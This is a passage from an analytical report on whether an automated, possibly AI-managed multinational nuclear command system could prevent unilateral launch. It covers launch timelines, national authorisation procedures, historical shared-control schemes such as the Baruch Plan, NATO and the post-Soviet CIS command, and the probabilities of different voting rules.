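# AI-managed multinational control of nuclear weapons: whether automated command systems can prevent unilateral launch

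## Who can order a nuclear launch today, and which launches a shared system would have to stop

AI-managed multinational control of nuclear weapons is a hypothetical arrangement in which several governments must consent before anyone can use a nuclear weapon, and an automated system, perhaps including artificial intelligence, enforces that rule. It is meant to prevent unilateral launch, meaning nuclear use that one leader or government orders without the other members' consent. Nine states have nuclear weapons today (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea), and each decides for itself whether to use them.

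No government appears to have proposed AI-managed multinational control of nuclear weapons as a whole, so anyone judging the idea has to draw on separate work on international ownership of the bomb, joint decisions inside alliances, coded locks on weapons, and rules for military AI. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford University's security centre, discusses the American offer of 1946 to put nuclear resources under the United Nations alongside a call for rules on AI, but does not combine them into one scheme. Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons oppose giving AI this kind of control. A 2025 policy briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, calls for limits on AI in nuclear command and describes wide agreement that AI should have no part in a launch.

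### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry the order. The American version is the best documented. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five jobs that the Pentagon gives it: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and ready. Successive governments built it piecemeal from the 1950s onwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. Any step that required another country's consent to a launch would have to fit into this collection of systems.

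Launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands, leaves the least time to decide. *All the King's Weapons*, a study by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the US sequence. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile almost immediately. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Duty teams judge how much to trust the signal. If it looks serious, they bring increasingly senior people into a conference call, which the president may join within minutes of the launch. Ground radars can add separate evidence about ten minutes into the flight.

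The president then hears the options. A military aide, always nearby, carries the "football", a briefcase that holds a book of prepared strikes. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a personal card, which only proves identity. The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Sending the message takes about a minute. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the crews receive it, while submarines need about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

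An incoming attack would leave little time for a second government to approve a launch. A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine closer to shore might take half that. In the 30-minute case, sending the order and firing the land-based missiles take the last three minutes, so the decision has to come by about minute 27. Radar evidence arrives around minute 10. That leaves 17 minutes at most to weigh the radar data, brief the president and decide, and some analysts put the president's own share at less than ten. If a foreign leader also needed ten minutes, and could start only when the president had finished, there would not be enough time for both decisions. The two leaders would have to decide at the same time, on the same data, over a link that an enemy would have every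 reason to cut. In the 15-minute case, detection, assessment and the decision would all have to be finished by minute 12.

NC3 also has to meet two competing demands. It must ensure that the forces fire when someone with authority orders it, which is called positive control, and that they never fire otherwise, which is called negative control. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Almost any safeguard against a stray launch, such as a second key or a code held somewhere else, could also prevent the forces from carrying out a proper order if it broke or an enemy destroyed it.

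The launch rules for American land-based missiles are meant to stop a rogue officer without blocking a valid order. Five crews of two officers share a squadron of fifty missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys, so no officer can launch alone. But only two of the five crews are needed, so that refusals or the loss of some crews do not stop a valid order. By Knight-Boyle's account, six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. A vote among governments might use similar rules, but its purpose would be the opposite, to give foreign governments a chance to refuse a launch.

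### Who holds the authority

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody else has to consent, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. This arrangement began as a way to restrain the use of the bomb. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive for the first atomic bombings, and surviving documents show that President Truman had little part in issuing it. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. The National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948. John F. Kennedy later told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to hold this power, and that he had it only because of history.

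The legal basis of the US president's authority to order a nuclear launch matters for any treaty that would share that authority. The Congressional Research Service treats the power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), pointing out that no US statute specifies who may order nuclear use, and that the Constitution divides military power between president and Congress without settling how that division applies to nuclear weapons. If the power is inherent in the office, a future president might argue that no agreement can take it away, whereas Wellerstein's view leaves more room to change it by ordinary means.

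For a time, presidents also delegated the power to launch. Dwight Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. He wanted a faster response in a crisis, because the country then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's orders to the forces. Under standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968, the president's death or disappearance during an attack would have set off a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Lyndon Johnson revised those orders after all his advisers urged him to. The last formal grant of advance authority seems to have ended in 1992. The standing orders had provided for decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the people whose order a launch requires. Requiring foreign consent to a launch would increase the number of such people.

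Wellerstein describes several arguments for letting one person order a launch. A crisis may demand speed, and an enemy may hope to paralyse a collective system by removing one of its necessary members. One remedy he mentions is to let the system fall back to a single decider in circumstances fixed beforehand. That may work inside one country, but in a multinational system it would give someone sole control in the middle of a crisis, and the safeguard would depend on who decides that those circumstances have arrived. Wellerstein gives less weight to the claim that only one person can be decisive. He also notes that civilian control of the military, often cited in favour of sole authority, is equally compatible with requiring two civilians to decide.

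The checks on an American president's power to order a launch today are mostly human. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an unexpected order would prompt questions and a conference of advisers, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Crews in underground capsules could hardly judge whether an order was legal, since they would know almost nothing about why it was given. Officials have sometimes improvised checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, though they had no duty to obey him over the president.

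Other states divide responsibility for a launch differently. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2019, and the table below follows it.

| State | Who can authorise use | Who else takes part | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Defence secretary and top military officer may advise, without a veto | Whether the order passes through the defence secretary |
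| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help to prepare the authorisation | Whether either of them can block it |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials authenticate the order; up to three secret deputies can stand in | Who the deputies are |
| France | President | The head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a second code | The emergency line of succession |
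| China | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Possibly the Communist Party's top committee | Whether the decision is really collective; who takes over if the leader dies |
| Israel | Prime minister with at least one other, probably the defence minister | Chief of staff | Whether the second person consents or merely authenticates |
| India | Political Council, with the final word for the prime minister | National security adviser, probably as a channel to the forces | How authority passes on if the prime minister dies |
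| Pakistan | A committee of civilian and military leaders under the prime minister | The committee seeks consensus, but a majority is enough | How far the military decides in practice |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Possibly senior officers | Almost everything, including any automatic response |

Even the American row rests on conflicting testimony. A senior Pentagon official told the Senate in 2017 that the chain of command runs through the defence secretary, but William Perry, a former defence secretary, said the order can go straight from the president to the commanders. The rows for Israel, which does not officially discuss its arsenal, and North Korea are closer to informed guesswork. Partners could hardly share control of a procedure that one of them refuses to describe, so some of this secrecy would have to end before any lock was worth building.

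The table also doesn't separate authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) draw this distinction in *Pressing the Button*. Leaders hold the authority, while crews and code-holders much further down hold the ability. The paper found no evidence that adversaries take states with collective procedures less seriously, which suggests that sharing authority need not weaken deterrence. This is encouraging but limited evidence for a shared system, because none of those procedures gives a foreign government a veto. NATO comes nearest, since its collective nuclear use requires consensus among members, but the United States, Britain and France can each still use their own weapons alone.

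### The launches a shared system might have to stop

Most people think of a unilateral launch as a deliberate order by one leader. That debate came back in May 2026 with the war in Iran, when *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that President Trump's psychological traits raised the risk of nuclear use. Insiders worry less about a president who wakes up one morning and starts a nuclear war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that the system offers little protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

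The law is also a weaker constraint in wartime. Weaver gave the example of a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. It could count as proportionate if someone could show it would have that effect. The officers who receive the order would make that judgement, with lawyers advising if there was time.

A foreign partner whose consent was required could refuse a launch, and the leader could not dismiss that partner, who might also weigh the deaths on each side differently. No country now has such a check. Some in Congress want a second American to agree first, but that person would still belong to the same government. Time is also less of an obstacle in an unprovoked first strike, because no missiles are incoming and hours of consultation would do the defender little harm. However, the foreign partner would have to control something needed to unlock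 the weapons. If a treaty changed only the legal authority, the Pentagon could still send a message with every valid code, and the crews would have no reason to doubt it.

A leader who orders a launch in good faith because of a false warning poses a different problem. The United States received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War. The present safeguard is to compare data from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually satellites and radars, and then rely on human judgement. The president can also wait, because American submarines might survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis.

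A foreign partner would need its own satellites and radars to provide an independent check, because one relying on the American feed could be misled by the same false warning. With only minutes to decide, a consent rule would probably work mainly by delaying launch, which in most cases would mean giving up launch on warning. Analysts disagree about whether that is a loss. Some hold that the option to fire promptly strengthens deterrence and that no president would act on ambiguous data. Lewis and Tertrais think a disarming surprise attack is so unlikely for most nuclear states that they could safely adjust procedures built around it. The loss would be more serious for a state with only a few weapons that are all easy to find.

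Existing safeguards are strongest against unauthorised launch, meaning nuclear use by people who have no legal authority to order it, such as a submarine crew or a regional commander. All the nuclear states except North Korea, about which little is known, claim to require two people at certain points in the chain. American crews check each order against sealed cards kept in safes. US submarines were the last part of the force to require a code from outside before firing, and have done so since about 1997. Requiring foreign consent would add little to these safeguards.

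British submarines are an exception. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence took the view that American-style coded locks were not relevant to them, because a launch already requires so many people to act together. A code held by a foreign partner would therefore be a new barrier. It would also conflict with Britain's plans for an attack that destroys its government. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter to every missile submarine commander with instructions for that situation, and retaliation has been among the options. Russia's last-resort system, Perimetr, raises the same problem. Duty officers can send launch orders through it if the leadership has switched it on, nuclear explosions have struck Russian soil and all contact with the political and military command is lost. A launch under either procedure is authorised, since the leader approved it beforehand. A shared system would have to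 forbid such orders or let the partners consent to them in advance, which would provide almost no check on a launch.

The next danger is that a host government, a mutinous unit or an invader might seize weapons that belong to someone else. The United States, for example, keeps B61 bombs at some NATO bases in Europe under its own operational control, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. Besides guards, the main protection against seizure is a permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that blocks detonation until someone enters the right code. Some states also store warheads separately. In 2019 China was still keeping them apart from its missiles, and Pakistan's strategic forces did not hold them in peacetime.

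If a host country seizes a nuclear weapon but not its code, requiring foreign consent to launch changes little, because the missing code is already an obstacle. The requirement helps more if the attackers also capture the owner's command post, because part of what they need would still be abroad. But a multinational arrangement might also base weapons in several partner countries, and each base would be another place where a government could change its mind and send in troops.

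Hidden weapons are the hardest case. If a state keeps some warheads out of the arrangement, it can launch them without the other members' consent, because the shared lock is not on them. Even one per cent of the US stockpile of nearly four thousand weapons would be almost forty, three times what the country owned in 1947. No current safeguard would reliably reveal a reserve of that size. Inspection might, and a shared system would depend on it far more than an ordinary arms treaty does, because a state that cheated could be the only one still able to fire at will, rather than just gaining some extra weapons.

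### The setting at the end of 2026

Diplomatic conditions for a shared system are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus on a final document. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that France plans a larger arsenal, China is expanding its forces and tested a missile over the Pacific in July, and the United States is investing in missile defence. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, saw no sign in September 2025 that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its launch decisions (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Governments have been willing to disavow the idea, though not yet in a formal commitment. Perry World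 House doubts that the old two-power model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers. It sees more hope in agreements about AI and nuclear weapons, a subject that governments have at least kept discussing even when they agree about little else.

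## Choosing the partners: shared control proposed and tried since 1946

Governments have proposed or tried shared control of nuclear weapons several times since 1946. For each attempt, we ask who had to consent to a launch, what physically enforced that rule, and whether one party could still have launched alone. The answers help show which partners could actually prevent a launch.

### International ownership: the Baruch Plan

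In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It drew on a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, so it wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous step, from mining uranium to making bomb material. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No government would then have a bomb, so partners would not need to vote on a launch.

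As the physical safeguard, the Acheson–Lilienthal group proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries. A government could still send troops to seize the plants on its own soil, but other countries would notice and have time to respond before it had built a weapon. During the transition, however, the United States could have launched alone, and the plan set no end date for the transition.

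Most of the quarrel was over Baruch's added demand for swift punishment of any country that broke the rules, with the permanent members of the Security Council giving up their veto over it. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to lose most votes in a United Nations full of American allies. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning the bomb first, destroying existing stocks within three months, and working out the controls afterwards. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

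Acheson thought the veto was not worth fighting over, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the Council's rules said. His reasoning seems right, and it also applies to a shared launch system. The threat of penalties is unlikely to restrain a leader who has already decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the lock itself has to prevent the launch.

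The dispute over timing was harder to resolve. The Americans would not disarm before the controls existed, and the Soviets would not open their country to inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb. Nuclear states that wanted to share control today would face a similar problem, since the first to give up sole control of its weapons would be at a disadvantage until the others followed.

### Two keys for one missile

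Britain and the United States had a simpler arrangement for the Thor missile. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated sixty of these American missiles from bases in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which remained American property. Both governments had to consent, and either country's officer could prevent a nuclear strike by not turning his key. However, both keys were at the same site, so one side's soldiers could have overpowered the other's officer and taken his key.

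But the keys covered only those sixty missiles. Britain also had its own bombers and bombs, and the United States had a far larger force elsewhere. For American bombers using British bases, Britain had to rely on a promise in a 1952 communiqué that the use of the bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. Members of Parliament complained that this was vague. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) recounts how their criticism led the British government to negotiate the Murphy–Dean agreement of 1958, which gave a more detailed procedure for joint authorisation but still put no British key in the American bombers.

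Italy had the same mix of physical controls and political agreements. Its Jupiter missiles, in place from 1960 to 1963, needed physical keys from both Italian and American personnel. The other American nuclear weapons in Italy did not need keys from both countries, although the two governments had agreed to decide together on their use.

### A jointly owned fleet

The Multilateral Force, a much more ambitious American idea, would have shared ownership of the weapons as well as the decision to fire them. US officials first raised it in 1960, and by 1963 they had in mind 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, all owned in common by the participating NATO members. Each crew would include sailors from at least three countries, making it hard for any one government to take over a ship. US officials hoped the force would give West Germany a role in nuclear defence and remove any temptation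 to build its own bomb.

The negotiators never settled who would have to consent to a launch. The United States insisted on a veto for itself, and the larger European members would probably have had one too. American officials hinted that they might reconsider their veto if Europe united politically. As long as that veto remained, the Europeans would be paying for missiles they could fire only with the agreement of the United States, which already had plenty of its own. Giving it up would have brought West Germany much closer to having its own nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union and several of Germany's neighbours were determined to prevent.

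The US Navy tested mixed crews from the middle of 1964 until the end of 1965 on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*. Sailors from West Germany, Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, Turkey and Britain made up roughly half the crew and served alongside Americans. The Navy considered the trial a success, and it is decent evidence that people from seven countries can run a warship together. But the ship was American, with an American captain and no Polaris missiles, so the trial did not show what such a crew would do if some of its governments ordered a launch and others forbade it.

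Harold Wilson's government in Britain disliked the mixed fleet and proposed an alternative in late 1964, the Atlantic Nuclear Force. Britain would commit its bombers and its planned Polaris submarines, the United States would provide at least as many submarines, and allies without nuclear weapons could join a smaller part of the force with mixed crews. The United States and Britain would each have a veto, as would France if it joined. But most of the force would still have had national crews, so a government that broke the agreement could have ordered its own crews to launch.

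Neither plan survived. France was hostile, Britain was lukewarm and many in Congress were sceptical, which left West Germany as the only important supporter. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964. The Soviet Union also made clear it would not sign a non-proliferation treaty while the fleet remained a possibility. NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group for consultation instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 then barred nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". A fleet owned jointly with non-nuclear states would now break the treaty, so a shared system that included such states could give them a say in the launch but not part ownership of the weapons.

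### NATO: consensus on paper

NATO's present arrangement gives its members that kind of say. The United States keeps about a hundred B61 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In a war, allied pilots would drop some of them and American pilots the rest. Under NATO's stated policy, a nuclear mission needs the approval of the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. The group includes every NATO member except France and works by consensus.

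Formally, each of more than two dozen governments can refuse, but Majnemer finds that most of the allies could do little if one refused and the United States went ahead anyway. Some members have agreed to support a nuclear mission with ordinary aircraft, for example by refuelling the bombers or attacking air defences. They could withhold that help, but the United States could use its own aircraft or find a few willing allies. During the Cold War, it refused to give NATO as a whole a veto and promised only to consult if time and circumstances allowed. None of this applies to the rest of the US arsenal.

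The countries that host the bombs have more leverage, but it depends on who flies the aircraft. Majnemer puts 10 to 15 bombs at Ghedi and 20 to 30 at Aviano, both in Italy. Italian aircraft would carry the bombs at Ghedi, so Italy could stop those missions by grounding its pilots. American aircraft would carry the bombs at Aviano, and to stop them Italy would have to close its airspace or physically obstruct the forces of its main ally. Turkey has no pilots assigned to the bombs at Incirlik, but it does not let the United States base aircraft there permanently, so American crews would first have to fly in and collect the weapons. Even where local pilots would carry the bombs, the United States could decline to hand them over and fly them out instead.

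Some host countries obtained written promises. The Italian agreement of 1962 allowed the use of the weapons "only in agreement with" both governments. Canada reached an agreement in 1963, after Lester Pearson had assured voters that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". The Canadian agreement required authorisation by both governments, but consultation beforehand only "where practical". Canada's military had objected to requiring a second approval for weapons meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, arguing that it made little sense when the bombers were already overhead.

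The officers largely got their way in 1965, when the two governments agreed on detailed procedures that listed emergencies in which NORAD's commander could act without Canadian approval. These included a Soviet attack on North America and an attack on a NATO ally, the situations for which Canada had accepted the weapons. Anyone drafting a consent rule today would face the same pressure to add emergency exceptions, and a few reasonable-sounding ones could remove most of the rule's effect.

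Several other host agreements are still secret, so there may be stronger promises than these. In 1968 NATO also agreed to give "special weight", but not a formal veto, to the views of host countries and of those providing the delivery aircraft or missiles. Hosts have reason to refuse a launch, because an enemy might strike the bases before it or retaliate against them afterwards, whether or not the host had agreed. Majnemer cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike. Such reluctance makes these hosts plausible partners for a system meant to hold back a launch, though it worries allies closer to Russia, who want the threat to be believable.

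For the bombs in Europe, the other NATO members' consent therefore depends mainly on trust in the United States. Majnemer thinks President Trump's treatment of the allies has weakened that trust and that the old ambiguity over who decides may become harder to maintain.

### The Commonwealth of Independent States

The nearest thing to multinational command over a large nuclear arsenal came about by accident. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 29,000 nuclear weapons were spread across its former territory, with the long-range ones in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine had the third-largest arsenal in the world, which Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, puts at 176 missiles with 1,240 warheads, plus 44 bombers and hundreds of cruise missiles. Kazakhstan had the fourth-largest, with 104 missiles carrying ten warheads each, and Belarus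 had 81 single-warhead missiles.

The command system's cables and chain of command all led to Moscow, so nobody could simply divide it along the new borders. The United States also did not want four nuclear powers instead of one. Its secretary of state, James Baker, said on 12 December that a single authority should control the weapons, but that it could be based on collective decisions. Some of the republics liked the idea. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, had already called for dual control in November, so that his country would not become a "nuclear hostage" of Russia.

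#### Who had to consent

Most of the former republics joined a loose successor body, the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), which took over the Soviet strategic forces under a joint command. At Almaty on 21 December, the four countries with long-range weapons agreed that their leaders should concur on any use, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky, 1995). Under the Minsk agreement of 30 December, the Russian president would decide "in agreement with" the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and in consultation with the other members.

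That wording gives three foreign leaders a veto, but the veto's reach is uncertain. De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, thought the procedure would probably have worked like NATO's, with Moscow consulting the others if there was time. They also thought the veto covered only weapons outside Russia. If so, more than two-thirds of the old Soviet arsenal was never under shared control. Skootsky's summary of the Minsk agreement mentions only consultation, not a veto.

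#### Who held the codes

The Soviet Union had designed its launch procedure so that no one person could give the order. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for sending codes. One device checked and combined the codes from the president and the defence minister, and a second device added the code from the General Staff. The combined code went to the commanders of the forces chosen for the launch. Their crews needed further codes to unlock the missiles.

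Launch authority stayed in Moscow, passing to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the CIS forces. For a time, the commander of the CIS strategic forces also had a nuclear briefcase. The leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan asked for a key to the weapons on their territory but received only a special telephone line to Shaposhnikov.

Russia could therefore have launched alone. The leaders in Kyiv, Minsk and Almaty held none of the codes the missiles needed, and the old system let the top leadership in Moscow fire land-based missiles without going through the officers in between. The Russian president may also have had legal authority to skip the telephone consultation. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017) report in *Interpreting the Bomb* that in January 1992 Nazarbayev told the French foreign minister that a secret decree by Yeltsin allowed the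 Russian president to order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. The story rests on Nazarbayev's word, but even if it is false, the three leaders had only a promise to protect them from a unilateral Russian launch.

Ukraine did have cruder ways to stop a launch. De Andreis and Calogero point out that someone could have parked a truck on top of a missile silo, and Ukrainian politicians talked of covering the silos with sand. Either might have worked, but only if Ukraine had known in advance that Russia was planning a launch and had acted early enough.

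#### What administrative control gave Ukraine

Ukraine had an obvious reason to want a real veto. If Russia fired missiles from Ukrainian soil, the retaliation would fall on Ukraine even if its government had opposed the launch. Relations with Moscow were also deteriorating, chiefly over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. In April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk decreed that Ukraine would take "administrative control" of the strategic forces on its territory.

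This gave Ukraine authority over the people, the bases and everything else except operational control. That power, to fire the missiles, stayed in Moscow. Kyiv paid and housed the troops, and over the next two years most of them swore loyalty to Ukraine. By mid-1993, according to Budjeryn, the guards at the main warhead stores had taken the Ukrainian oath.

The Ukrainian government also looked for a way to block a launch. At a defence council meeting that April, the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems confirmed that engineers could not add a "blocking button" to the command system unless Russia agreed. A week later, parliament ordered work on technical means of preventing a launch from Ukraine.

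According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Wants Own Finger on Nuclear Button* (1993), Moscow agreed to a procedure that would send launch orders through the headquarters of the missile army in the Ukrainian city of Vinnitsa, instead of straight to the silos. The commander there would telephone Kravchuk for approval before passing the order on. Sinovets and Budjeryn add that Kravchuk and the commander, General Mikhtyuk, were to exchange codes. But the codes did not lock the missiles, so the general could still have passed the order on if Kravchuk had refused. In April 1993 he had not yet sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Ukraine's veto therefore depended on whether the general would obey Kravchuk over the Russian president.

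Ukrainian lawyers raised another difficulty that would affect any shared system with non-nuclear members. Ukraine had promised to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and the treaty bars such states from receiving control over nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly. Serhij Semenets, a member of the parliament's disarmament commission, took this to exclude even the power to block a launch. The treaty does not define control. An American draft of 1966 had defined it as the ability to fire without the agreement of an existing nuclear state, which would have allowed non-nuclear states a veto, but the final text left out this definition. Governments planning a shared system would therefore do well to settle beforehand whether a veto counts as control.

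#### How long Ukraine would have needed to take over

A host that cannot block a launch today may still be able to take over the weapons later. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite estimates that Ukraine could have gained control over launches in six to eighteen months. Ukraine had unusual advantages for a host country, because its firms had built the SS-24 missile, designed guidance systems and made the devices that blocked unauthorised launches of Soviet missiles. The locks on the bombers' cruise missiles were even weaker. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, called them "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

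Even with control over launches, Ukraine would not have had a useful force straight away. Its 46 SS-24 missiles had a minimum range of about 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. The older SS-19s could reach Moscow, but they used toxic liquid fuel and depended on Russia for maintenance. De Andreis and Calogero thought Ukraine probably could not retarget the missiles because it lacked the necessary satellite data. The Ukrainian space agency estimated that a guidance system for the SS-24 and plants for enriching uranium and making warheads would together cost around $3 billion.

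There is little sign that the government meant to do any of this. The chief of the general staff later said nobody had asked him to prepare options for taking operational control. Reports from 1993 of Ukrainian tampering with the command system are hard to confirm, and Sinovets and Budjeryn note that Russia had reasons to spread alarm. Still, the estimates show that control depends heavily on where the weapons are. A code held abroad may stop a host from firing for months, but a host with good engineers and undisturbed possession might eventually bypass it.

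#### How the arrangement ended

The joint command lasted about eighteen months. Russian commanders hoped it would preserve a common military space, while Ukraine saw it as a temporary measure on the way to full independence. Officers had to choose between competing oaths, and in February 1992 the crews of six bombers took their aircraft from a Ukrainian base to Russia. The CIS abolished the command on 15 June 1993. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, argued that neither the command nor the CIS was a state, so neither could have the right to control nuclear weapons. The three briefcases went back to the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff.

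If a Ukrainian general's memoirs are accurate, a Russian deputy defence minister made another offer of shared control as late as 1994. He proposed leaving the missiles in Ukraine under Russian operational control, while Ukraine would keep administrative control and gain the ability to block a launch. This was more than Ukraine had obtained in 1992. Ukraine's foreign ministry stopped the idea because operating the missiles together would have required a close alliance with Russia, the country Ukraine most feared.

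Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up the weapons in return for reactor fuel and security assurances, and joined the NPT that December. The last warheads left in May 1996. Belarus's new president, Alexander Lukashenko, suspended the withdrawal of its last eighteen missiles in 1995, but they were gone by November 1996. In 1992, Kazakhstan had given up its claim to be a "temporary" nuclear state, under American pressure and with a large oil investment at stake.

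Nobody tried to launch a missile under the CIS rules, so there is no direct evidence of how the consultations would have gone. But the arrangement had clear weaknesses even in peacetime. Russia kept everything needed for a launch, and Ukraine did not trust Russia enough to stay in a joint force. Partners who fear each other have the most reason to want a veto, but they may be the least willing to share bases, officers and communications for long. The United States and Russia also wanted a single nuclear successor to the Soviet Union, so the two strongest governments involved were working to end the arrangement rather than repair it.

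### European cooperation in 2025 and 2026

Doubts about American protection have brought Britain and France closer. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Emmanuel Macron said that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. They also set up a steering group of senior officials to oversee this coordination.

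Under the declaration, each leader can still order a launch without the other's consent, and neither country holds a key or code for the other's weapons. Coordination may make it easier for the two governments to act together in a crisis, but it does not allow either to stop the other from launching.

Macron went further in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in March 2026, announcing a policy of "forward deterrence" under which European partners could take part in exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. A country that accepted the aircraft would have about as much leverage as Italy has at Aviano. It could refuse to let them in or ask them to leave, but the pilots would be French and take orders from Paris.

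## Setting the voting rule

Governments that share a launch decision have to decide how many of them must agree before the weapons will work. A stricter rule prevents more wrongful launches, but also more of the launches that the members would have wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose five governments vote on a request to launch. Each votes independently, approving a justified launch with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how reliably a government would judge such a request.

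If all five must agree, the probabilities multiply. A justified launch goes ahead with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and an unjustified one with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If three of five are enough, exactly three governments can approve a launch in ten ways, exactly four in five ways, and all five in one. For an unjustified launch, the probabilities of these cases are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.0086.

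| Rule (illustrative figures) | Justified launch approved | Unjustified launch approved | Refusals needed to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government acting alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Any one of five | 0.99999 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Three of five | 0.991 | 0.0086 | 3 |
| Four of five | 0.919 | 0.00046 | 2 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.00001 | 1 |

The "any one of five" rule is closest to the present situation, in which several states can each launch alone. Each of the five is wrong only one time in ten, but the chance that at least one would approve an unjustified request put to all five is 41 per cent.

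Requiring three of five votes does better than leaving the decision to a single government, both at approving justified launches and at blocking unjustified ones. Whether to require more votes depends on how much worse a wrongful launch is than a failure to launch when it was justified. If both kinds of request are equally common, moving from three votes to four blocks another 7.3% of justified launches and 0.81% of unjustified ones, which is worthwhile if a wrongful launch is more than nine times as bad. Moving from four to five is worthwhile only if it is more than 729 times as bad. Some people would still require all five votes, because retaliation brings nobody back to life, whereas a wrongful launch could start a nuclear war.

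A simple majority would also let three partners fire a fourth member's weapons over its objection, which no nuclear state would accept. Requiring the owner's consent plus that of any two of the other four members would prevent this. With the same figures, the probability of launch is then 0.897 when it is justified and 0.0052 when it is not. A justified launch is almost as likely as if the owner decided alone, while an unjustified one is about nineteen times less likely. In theory, this is the most attractive rule for a state that wants to keep its deterrent but accepts a check on its own leader.

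### When the votes are not independent

All of these results assume that the governments make their mistakes independently. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* uses the same numbers to warn against this assumption. If one person misses an error one time in ten, it doesn't follow that five checkers will all miss it only once in 100,000 times.

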